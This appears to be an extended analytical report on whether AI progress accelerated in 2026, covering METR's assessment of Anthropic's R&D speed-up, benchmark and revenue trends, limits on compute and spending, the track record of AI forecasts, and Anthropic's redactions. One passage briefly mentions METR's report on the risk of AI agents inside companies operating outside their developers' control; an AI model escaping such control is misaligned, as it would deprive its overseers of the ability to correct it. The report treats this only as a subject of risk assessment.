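| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Moving the break by one model more than doubled the apparent acceleration, because the second line is fitted to very few scores. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above the old line, but the next release, Opus 4.7, scored only 1.0 above it, which on its own would have looked like an unchanged trend. METR had another half-year of models, including unreleased ones, and found a ratio close to the lower one. Its result is much better evidence than any fit from the spring.

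METR compared an earlier average rate with a later one, which shows that progress sped up but not that it is still speeding up. The published estimates rose during the autumn, from at least 1.5 at the release of Opus 5.5 to 1.7 in the system card for Haiku 5.5 and then 1.9. But METR attributes the last increase to its inclusion of unreleased models, so the rise may be due more to better data than to a growing rate.

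### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

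In an interview, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 29 November).

Both statements can be true. If each improvement takes 40% more research effort than an equal improvement did a year earlier, and AI raises researchers' output by 40% over the same year, the index rises at a constant rate. Without AI, its rise would slow, so a chief executive could truthfully call AI's contribution major. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements. An interview about a company's successes is weaker evidence than a measured trend, so the October report should count for more until DeepMind publishes newer scores.

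OpenAI's record is also mixed, because its loss improved faster but its scores on the capabilities index did not. The strongest measured case for an acceleration in 2026 therefore comes from one company, Anthropic. It may simply be catching up with its competitors or pulling ahead of them. It may also use AI more effectively in its research than they do, in which case their progress should speed up later.

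Revenue gives some independent evidence, since customers pay for usefulness, not benchmark scores. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of 2026, an annualised rate of 81 times. Over a longer period it had grown about tenfold a year. Todd points out that some of this growth came from taking market share from OpenAI, which can't continue once Anthropic has most of the market. Revenue also depends on prices, sales staff and the supply of chips, so it can confirm a large change in usefulness but can't show exactly when it happened.

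### Reasons to expect a slowdown

Part of the recent growth may come from a one-time increase in the share of training budgets that developers spend on reinforcement learning. That share began small. A company that raises it from 1% to 10% can do ten times as much reinforcement learning without spending more overall, and going from 10% to 50% gives another factor of five. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the fast scaling probably could not last much more than another year. It also mentions Toby Ord's view that the growth has come mainly from the extra compute that models use while answering, which would become expensive for similar reasons.

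The post describes a scenario in which growth starts to slow in 2026 and returns to a seven-month doubling time in 2027. METR's November estimate of 3.6 months is evidence against a slowdown starting in 2026. The post could still be right about why growth would slow but wrong about when, because companies have also been raising their total spending and improving their methods. Even if the doubling time did return to seven months, two years of doubling every 3.5 months would leave the horizon about ten times longer than it would otherwise have been.

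Training data could run short in a similar way, because more training on the same problems soon stopped helping in Chen and colleagues' experiments. As models improve, companies need harder problems, which fewer people can write or check. Models can generate problems in mathematics and programming, so this limit should appear first in work where judging an answer takes an expert's time.

The limits to growth are easiest to calculate for spending. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital projects in 2025, Tom's Hardware reported, and Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* gives plans for 2026 that add up to as much as $740 billion, an increase of about 80%. If spending kept growing at that rate, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of what the United States produces in a year. Growth will almost certainly slow before then.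 The building boom has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. In November the Bank of England warned that AI borrowing was adding to financial risk, Reuters reported. If investors lose confidence, spending could fall quickly even while the technology is improving.

New power stations, grid connections and chip factories take years to build, so a shortage of energy or chips in 2028 could follow from decisions that companies and governments have already made. These supply limits are of little use for predicting progress over the next few months, because developers will mostly use data centres that already exist or are nearly finished.

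METR looked for obstacles of this kind at Anthropic. It saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, training compute, compute for experiments or data would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident, because its understanding of possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The finding also covers only one company and one year. It is good evidence against a slowdown in early 2027, but most of the arguments about money and energy concern later years.

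The effect of a slowdown in compute growth depends on where progress now comes from. If better algorithms and AI assistance produced most of Anthropic's recent gains, flat compute budgets would slow progress less than they would have in 2022. But the experiments used to test algorithms need compute, and so do AI assistants. Nobody has published a measurement of how quickly a leading company's models would improve with a fixed supply of chips.

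A trend can flatten because the tests are saturated, so a reported slowdown deserves attention only if the best models still fail many of the test problems.

### Where models improve fastest and slowest

The rate of progress differs greatly between kinds of work, which a single overall rate does not show. Progress has been very fast where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and the games of ARC-AGI-3.

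METR found in its original study that models did worse on tasks with more of the complications of real work. Performance on such tasks is also much harder to measure. In METR's later research, models did substantially worse when METR judged the result as a whole instead of running automatic tests. A program can pass every test and still lack the documentation or structure that colleagues would need.

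However, models can improve just as quickly in fields where they perform worse. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, starting from different levels. Suppose the horizon in one field is 100 times shorter than in software, and both double every four months. A hundredfold increase takes about 6.6 doublings, so that field is about 27 months behind. If the doubling time were seven months, it would be nearly four years behind. People in different jobs would then notice the same progress at quite different times.

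The Remote Labor Index gives the best public evidence about work with less tidy results. It tests AI agents on freelance projects that professionals were paid to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent scored 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% each for Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

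A rise from one project in 40 to two in five in about a year is hard to reconcile with the idea that rapid progress is limited to automatically graded tasks. It weakens but doesn't remove the most important caveat about METR's findings. Freelance projects have a written brief and a definite product, so they are more clearly defined than most office jobs, in which people have to find out what needs doing and work with colleagues for months. Even on these projects, Fable 5.2 fell short of the professional nearly three times in five. No model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee in a trial on Epoch's own work, which suggests that the gap is larger in permanent jobs.

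The scores also can't show whether progress on freelance work is accelerating. Even if the underlying ability grows steadily, percentage scores rise slowly near zero, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100. The gap between 21% and 41.3% looks large partly because it lies in the range where scores rise quickly. The models also differ in more than their release dates.

The length of task that models complete half the time can grow faster than the length they complete 80% of the time. Opus 4.5 set a record for the 50% horizon, but its 80% horizon of 27 minutes was about the same as that of older models. METR says that the two horizons have followed very similar trends, so this may have been a temporary gap or noise. The 80% horizon is still more useful to a company that can't check every result, though even 80% reliability is too low for many jobs. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon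 because measuring it would require many more tasks, most of them very short. There are therefore almost no measurements of progress toward the reliability that would let people stop checking results.

### Observations that would separate the three possibilities

Anthropic's index should make the answer fairly clear within a year. The table starts from the internal model that scored 186.3 in November 2026. The old rate is 15.5 points a year, and the current rate is 1.9 times that. The last row shows the result if the current rate doubles smoothly over the year.

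| If progress is | Points gained by November 2027 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing to the old rate | 15.5 | About 202 |
| Steady at the 2026 rate | 29.5 | About 216 |
| Still speeding up | 44 | About 230 |

The rows are about 14 points apart, and the interval for one model on Epoch AI's index was about 7 points wide in 2025. Six months would probably be too short to tell the rows apart, but a year should be enough if the benchmarks stay difficult. Anthropic would have to keep counting unreleased models in the same way, because otherwise a change in what it releases could look like a change in pace.

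To test whether growth in the time horizon is steady or accelerating, METR would need many more tasks that take people between a week and several months, with measured times instead of estimates. It could then run old and new models on the same tasks under the same rules about cheating. A constant doubling time would support steady growth, and one that kept shrinking would support acceleration. Measuring the human times would be slow and expensive, since timing five people on a month-long task would take five months of skilled work.

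Telling a bottleneck from a lack of good tests requires data on inputs such as compute and spending. If growth slowed soon after reinforcement learning stopped taking a larger share of compute, while models still failed many test problems, that would support the explanation that reinforcement learning gave a one-off boost. If spending levelled off and scores kept rising at the same rate, limits on money and energy would matter less than many people expect. A fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed score would be especially informative, because it would show the effect of better methods separately from that of larger budgets.

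If AI assistance caused Anthropic's acceleration, DeepMind's and OpenAI's indices should also begin to rise faster as those companies use AI for more of their research. If they come to use it as heavily as Anthropic does and their indices don't speed up, the cause was probably something particular to Anthropic.

The most direct test would be for a company to assign comparable research projects at random to teams using its newest internal model and teams using one from a year earlier, then compare how much each team improved a small model with the same compute. Repeating this with every new generation would show whether AI's contribution is growing, without relying on researchers' beliefs about their own speed. However, a company racing its rivals is unlikely to accept slowing down half the teams.

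## How earlier forecasts of AI ability turned out

Since at least 2021, people have published forecasts of AI ability with specific numbers and dates, and enough of those dates have passed to compare the forecasts with the results. Most are about benchmark scores a year or two ahead. A few are about how useful models would be to their users, and these have generally been less accurate.

### Forecasts that were too low

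In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, started a contest to forecast the best scores on four benchmarks on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. One was MATH, a set of competition problems for high school students. The best model at the time scored 6.9% on it. The forecasters came from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities, and they typically combined past trends, base rates and expert opinion.

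| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 68% |
| Something Something v2 (video) | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to mislead a model) | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the MATH and MMLU results were far out in the tails of the forecasters' distributions. Steinhardt himself had expected even slower progress on MATH. Hypermind's software limited how wide a range forecasters could enter, but this can't fully explain the miss. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. The score models reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

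This well-known underestimate was partly an accident of timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from its Minerva model, on the day the forecasts came due. If Google had published it a day later, the best score on the closing date would have been about 7%, and the forecasts would have been slightly too high.

Google had trained Minerva on about 26 billion tokens of mathematical text. This fits the third view, that models improve where developers supply training data. Nobody could have told from past MATH scores that a developer was about to do this.

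For the second year, Steinhardt entered his own forecasts after listing the improvements he expected and guessing how much each would add. This went much better. The MATH score of 69.6% fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, and the MMLU score fell at the 66th (Steinhardt, 2023, *AI forecasting two years in*). He had named most of the sources of improvement but forgot that the next models would train on more data as well as being larger. The Hypermind forecasters were close on MATH but again far too low on MMLU. One participant in that contest skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months, so some of the others' error came from lacking information that a few people already had.

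In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 subject experts and superforecasters. A superforecaster is a generalist with a strong record of accurate predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what later happened:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
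|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four failures are related, since anyone who underestimated language models in general would have gotten all four wrong. But the participants were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least 30 times more carbon dioxide from the air than they actually did.

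### One benchmark, a surprise and an accurate forecast

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. In late 2024, the best score rose from 2% to 25.2% within about a month, when OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3. The jump surprised the benchmark's makers. Around the same time, people forecast several scores for the end of 2025 in the AI Digest survey. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median forecasts of 421 people with the results. It lists o3's FrontierMath score as 24% rather than 25.2%.

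| Benchmark | Best score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; human experts score 1) | 0.60 (0.61 after o3) | 1.1 | 1.13 |

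On the four percentage scores, the median forecast was off by 10 points on average, while a forecast of no change after o3 would have been off by 30. This supports the first view, that ability follows measurable curves, although it came right after a jump that fits the second view. The two results are compatible because the jump came with a new training method, which developers improved over the following year.

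Some forecasters expected SWE-Bench Verified scores to rise quickly because companies tune their models for it, which is the third view applied to a single test. They guessed too high. On Cybench, many guessed too low because they expected companies to avoid publishing high scores that might suggest dangerous hacking skills.

The same respondents forecast revenue less accurately than benchmark scores. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting point of $4.7 billion, which explains only part of the error, because even tripling the correct figure of about $6.4 billion gives $19.2 billion. Their revenue forecast was too low even though half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

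### Forecasts that were too high

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. They predicted how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result and paid them for accuracy.

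For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the answers correspond to these times:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 61 |
| Forecast by machine learning experts | 62 |
| Forecast by the developers | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 80 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The confidence interval runs from 102 to 139 minutes, so it only just excludes no effect but clearly excludes every forecast. The developers' estimate after the trial is the most troubling number in the table. They had just done the work and still believed AI had saved them a fifth of their time, which is a reason to distrust staff surveys about how much AI speeds up research.

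The result doesn't show that the models lacked ability, because the projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, the developers knew them extremely well, and fewer than half of the developers had used Cursor before. The figure is also out of date. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the experiment with 57 developers (METR, 2026). The ten who had taken part before now took 18% less time with AI (with an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less. METR considers these numbers unreliable, because many developers refused to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. AI presumably helps most on those tasks, so the real time saving was probably larger.

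Forecasts of ability have also been too high. The scenario "AI 2027", published in April 2025, predicted that the best score on SWE-Bench Verified would reach 85% by the middle of that year. The actual best was 74.5%, by Claude Opus 4.1.

In January 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, projected that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to twelve months, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). The later deadline, January 2027, is close. Most of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed human help in October, so the forecast looks likely to fail there, though "most" and "from start to finish" can be interpreted in different ways.

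### Grading "AI 2027"

"AI 2027" comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. It follows a fictional company from unreliable agents in 2025 to superintelligence by the end of 2027. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* presents it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case, so slower progress doesn't by itself refute what the group believed. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks it against the first year:

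| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Pace of METR's 80% time horizon | 1 | 1.04 or 0.66 |

The last row has two values because the group published a graph with an error. Progress matched the intended curve but was a third slower than on the published one.

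The group concluded that events moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace. That figure averages over categories. Averaging over individual predictions gives 75%, mainly because seven of the fifteen concern compute, which grew roughly as expected. The group was grading its own work, but it used the lower figure as its overall result. The scenario did worst on how much AI speeds up research on AI software. METR's trial had persuaded the group that its estimate for early 2025 was too high, and by the end of the year AI was helping about as much as the scenario had assumed it would at the start. The scenario was largely right that agents would impress in demonstrations, handle ordinary errands badly and become useful to programmers first.

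AI progress appears to be behind one of the scenario's predictions for the end of 2026 and ahead of another. The scenario predicted that models would complete tasks of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, 80% of the time. METR's November estimate of one working week is for the 50% horizon, so the 80% horizon must be less than a third of the predicted one. But in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress has nearly doubled that AI assistance alone now makes its progress 1.7 times as fast. They put this five months ahead of the scenario.

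In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam relies on OpenAI's records of real work inside the company. He argues that the length of task that models complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly in those records between June and October 2026 than the scenario or METR's trend implied. He uses hardly any data from Anthropic, which has not published the same detail, but the case for acceleration rests mostly on evidence about Anthropic. Naam could therefore be right about OpenAI even if progress at Anthropic is accelerating.

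### Which methods did best

The 2022 tournament offers the cleanest comparison because everyone answered the same questions. On the 38 questions that have resolved, neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts were more accurate than a formula that extended the current trend. The median of many people's answers was much more accurate than individual answers, but not more accurate than the formula.

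This is weaker support for trend lines in AI than it appears. The individuals were also less accurate than a formula that assumed nothing would change. Many of the 38 questions were about unlikely events or quantities that change slowly, such as the cost of hydrogen, and assuming no change works well for these. On the AI scores in the 2025 survey, that assumption produced three times the error of the median forecast.

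Extrapolating a trend also requires past results, and MATH, which was new in 2021, had few. A commenter on Steinhardt's first report suggested looking at how quickly scores had risen on other benchmarks after their release. On LAMBADA, for example, scores rose from 7.3% to 49% within a year. A forecaster who knew that would have considered a similar jump on MATH a real possibility.

Experts did better than superforecasters on AI, giving the four outcomes above an average probability of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. Across all questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Steinhardt's ranking of forecasts for MATH and MMLU also puts experts above superforecasters. The public forecasting site Metaculus and Steinhardt himself come first, followed by the tournament's AI experts, its superforecasters and finally Hypermind. This order is tentative because it covers only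 two benchmarks and he ranked the tournament's forecasts before they were due. Still, the superforecasters' first attempt looks bad, because they were 95% sure that MATH scores would be below 55% in 2024, and models passed 55% a year early.

Expert predictions are harder to grade when they don't include probabilities. The annual State of AI Report made 69 predictions between 2018 and 2025, and counts 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. It is hard to judge that 48% success rate without knowing how likely each prediction seemed when it was made.

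Scenarios have a similar problem. They can describe how events affect one another, which a trend line can't, but their dates have been less reliable than their descriptions. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", could pass for a somewhat garbled history of the years that followed, according to Astral Codex Ten. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades the main predictions of a well-known 2024 essay that forecast human-level AI by 2027. It rates three as on track, one as clearly wrong (that open models would fade), two as open and two as too early to judge.

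No fixed correction would have repaired these forecasts, because the direction of the error has changed. "AI 2027" was too fast for 2025. In 2026 even people who expected rapid progress were too slow:

- The author of Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) made a forecast of the time horizon in January that already seemed clearly too low by early March.
- The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, thezvi notes.
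- In August, Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures Project's model gave less than a 4% chance to the 1.7-fold acceleration that the group now infers for November.

### Forecasts for 2027 and for 2050

Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a survey in April and May, gives medians of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. These dates refer to different things, though news reports tend to present them side by side.

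| Milestone | Definition | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | A company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, enough to automate all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Artificial general intelligence (the institute's definition) | Beats 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 or 2047 |

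The institute's milestone has further conditions. The system must be on sale, it must cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and over half of the institute's panel must agree that it exists. The dates also assume that this happens before 2100, to which the median expert gives 80%. Combining that with the experts' other answers gives rough overall probabilities:

by 2039: 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%  
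by 2050: 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%  
by 2065: 0.80 × 0.75 = 60%

So the year by which experts think the milestone is more likely than not is later than 2050.

Replacing AI researchers is a much narrower achievement than replacing lawyers and managers, but this explains little of the gap, because the AI Futures Project expects only about a year between the narrow milestone and the broad one. The middle of its range gives even odds of the broad milestone, top-expert-dominating AI, by the end of 2027. That milestone also requires more ability than the institute's, since it means beating the best people in each field. The institute's conditions about price, sale and agreement push its date back, because companies hold models for months before release and panels take time to agree. Allowing a generous five years for all this still leaves a gap of about 15 years.

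The two groups also answered at different times. Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. If the panel's forecast moved as far, the two groups would still be more than a decade apart. That gap would reflect a real disagreement, mainly about whether AI that automates its own research would quickly become good at everything else. Someone who doubts this could accept a superhuman researcher in 2027 and still answer 2050 to the institute's question.

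The panel's short-term forecasts already look too low. When its survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert gave a 50% chance of the horizon reaching 8 hours by 2030, but if it doubled every seven months from Mythos Preview's figure, it would get there by early 2027. This is only a modest reason to expect the panel to move its dates earlier, because in the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions had no clear connection with their views on long-term risk.

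The AI Futures Project's forecasts raise a different worry, because their dates move a lot. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for that milestone had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had barely changed and that they felt somewhat more confident. The large revision came less than three months later. Forecasters are right to revise their dates on new evidence, but a forecast that one company's data can move by three years is likely to move again.

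The group supports its new date with several methods, which give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. These dates agree partly because most of the methods draw on METR's report or on Anthropic's own figures. One method extrapolates from employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up. In METR's 2025 trial, people reported a speedup when AI had in fact slowed them down. Thezvi thinks the evidence does point towards shorter timelines, but puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

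### How far the record can be trusted

Forecasts that miss badly become better known than accurate ones. Far more people have heard that forecasters expected 13% on MATH and models reached 50% than that forecasters expected 40% on FrontierMath and models reached 40.7%. Researchers also tend to publish benchmarks on which current models do badly, so when models scored 6.9% on MATH, a forecast had far more room to be too low than too high. People who volunteer numerical forecasts of AI are unlikely to be typical experts, which Steinhardt suspects is one reason the experts did well in 2023.

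A more serious gap is that every resolved forecast was about an ability chosen in advance, so even a perfect record on MATH and MMLU would leave the second view's main claim untested. The successful forecasts show that some advances can be predicted, but they cover only abilities that someone had already designed a test for.

The median of many informed forecasts of benchmark scores is accurate enough for planning about a year ahead, if planners allow for errors of 10 to 20 points, and for much larger ones when a benchmark is new or a training method has just changed. OpenAI's forecasts of GPT-4's performance from small training runs suggest that a developer can predict its own models more accurately. Forecasts of time saved or money earned need wider ranges, and users' own estimates of the time they saved are a poor substitute for timing them.

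Forecasts of when AI will replace whole professions have no comparable track record, because almost none of the predicted dates have arrived. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 will be among the first that can be checked. Early in 2026, the group guessed that by the end of the year it would still be hard to be highly confident either way about 2027, and so far that guess has held up.

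## How much of the uncertainty comes from evidence the companies withhold

The forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 is based largely on METR's investigation of Anthropic. Outsiders can't check most of the evidence behind that investigation because Anthropic removed it before publication. This suggests that forecasts would be much better if companies published what they know. METR's staff saw the private data and then described how sure they felt, which allows a rough test of that idea.

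### What METR saw and what it could publish

METR called its report *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Its staff had eleven weeks of access. Thezvi quotes METR's own summary of the material, which included:

- scores of unreleased models, with sample tasks and the cost of running the agents
- records of how efficiently Anthropic's pretraining and reinforcement learning had used compute and data over time
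- training compute, broken down by type of training
- headcounts, and which staff had produced which advances
- code output, spending on AI agents, and surveys of how much staff thought AI helped them
- Anthropic's forecasts of how a future model would measure up

METR's interviews with staff excluded particularly sensitive topics by agreement. In a few cases, Anthropic judged relevant information too sensitive to share even with METR.

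The forecasts bear most directly on how predictable these models are. If Anthropic's staff regularly predict a model's scores before training it, and are usually right, there is more evidence for the first view (that ability follows measurable curves) than the public record contains. Anthropic would lose very little by publishing its forecasts after the models are released, since rivals could already see the scores.

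In return for giving METR access, Anthropic could redact anything in METR's report that was not already public. METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. METR submitted about 100 pages and says Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". In the German version of its text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR adds that it cannot clearly describe some of the redactions without revealing what they hide. It concludes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

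The redactions make some findings harder to check than others. Readers can still compare the estimated pace of progress with published scores. But Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which is the part forecasters need most for 2027. Readers learn that METR saw nothing likely to stop progress within a year, but they can't see what it examined.

Readers therefore have to judge how far to trust METR. It is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Thezvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding more credible than if it had confirmed what they already thought. But METR needs the companies' goodwill for its next investigation. Anthropic was also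 preparing to sell shares to the public when the report came out, and news that its progress had doubled served its interests.

Companies can be studied with less redaction than this. METR said of its spring Frontier Risk Report, which covered four companies, that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where marked in the text. That report was about the risk that AI agents inside a company might operate outside the company's control. METR could presumably discuss that risk without explaining how to train a better model, whereas an explanation of why models are improving faster comes close to instructions for training one.

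### Risk reports and the evidence behind them

Anthropic also publishes reports assessing the risks of its models, including the risk that AI speeds up AI research too much. The public text gives conclusions and summaries. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic's argument in the February 2026 report relied substantially on non-public evidence from internal research tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company.

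Even after seeing this evidence, METR (2026) concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised the survey's sample size, its coarse questions and Anthropic's framing of it, and noted that people answer such questions inaccurately. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. None of these faults came from secrecy. If Anthropic had published every answer to the survey, outsiders would have spotted the weakness sooner, but the survey would still have been weak evidence.

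The August report is a more favourable case. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that Claude produced a "large majority" of the code merged into its production codebases and that AI made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. Two months later, METR's private data implied that AI assistance alone had raised the pace by a factor of about 1.7. Someone who believed the public version in August would not have been far wrong, and the private evidence mainly gave better grounds for believing the number.

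METR's *Updates* shows that METR published its review of the August report's section on automated research on the same day as its main findings. A heading in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's response to the company's risk reporting as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk is low.

In the summer, an outsider had little chance of settling the matter from public data. Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried in July with a single published figure: Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024 (Kwa 2026). He assumed that a line of code was worth as much as before and applied several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's output. Others at METR disagreed. The assumption about code is the weak point, because if nobody would have bothered to write half the new lines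 by hand, the real increase is fourfold. A researcher's output also differs from the company's progress, which depends on compute for experiments as well. Kwa's estimate was above two and the company's was below two, but nobody outside the company could say whether they measured the same thing. Internal data can help a great deal in resolving such a dispute.

### Unreleased models as missing data

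Without the internal models, one could still claim that Anthropic's pace had not changed apart from one jump. Their absence also makes the public picture late. In November 2026 the best released Claude model scored 179.4 on Anthropic's capabilities index and the best internal one scored 186.3. At the company's recent rate of about 29.5 points a year, the public was roughly three months behind:

(186.3 − 179.4) / 29.5 = 0.23 years = 2.8 months

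A constant delay does little harm to a forecast, because it moves the whole line to the right without changing its slope. A changing delay is worse. Suppose that a company's models improve by 30 points a year, and that the gap between finishing a model and releasing it grows from one month to four over the year. The public then sees only nine months of work in twelve:

apparent progress = 30 × (12 − 3)/12 = 22.5 points

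An outsider would conclude that progress had slowed by a quarter, although only the release policy had changed. If companies begin to hold back their strongest models for safety reasons, public trend lines will bend downwards in the same way. To correct for this, outsiders need only each model's score and the date its training ended.

Including internal models can make the record look worse as well as better. The August model, for example, fell short of Opus 5.5. The record also has gaps in its early years. The Indian Express reports that METR identified an unreleased Anthropic model from 2022. Few models exist from those years, so adding one could noticeably change the baseline for any claim of acceleration.

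Even a released model may do more inside the company than outside it. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster whom thezvi quotes, estimates that companies can run their models with something like 10,000 times as much compute as outsiders can. His figure is rough, but the companies surely have more compute.

### Training compute, and how outsiders got it wrong

Outsiders had to guess how much compute Anthropic used to train this year's Claude models until Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most had used less than 10^26 FLOP. Some used clearly less than that, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

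It is easy to see how outsiders came to overestimate the figure. One way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time. Take an invented cluster of 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second and achieving 40% of that. Running for 90 days, it would perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds = 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

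But if the final training run used a quarter of the chips for 30 days and the rest of the work was experiments, training the model took only a twelfth of that compute, or 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. Satellite pictures and purchase records can reveal the cluster, but companies keep secret how they divide its time between the final run and experiments.

Errors of this size affect forecasts that relate scores to compute. An outsider who estimates a model's compute at three times its true value will underestimate what its developer can do with a given amount of compute, and will then expect too little from the developer's next compute budget.

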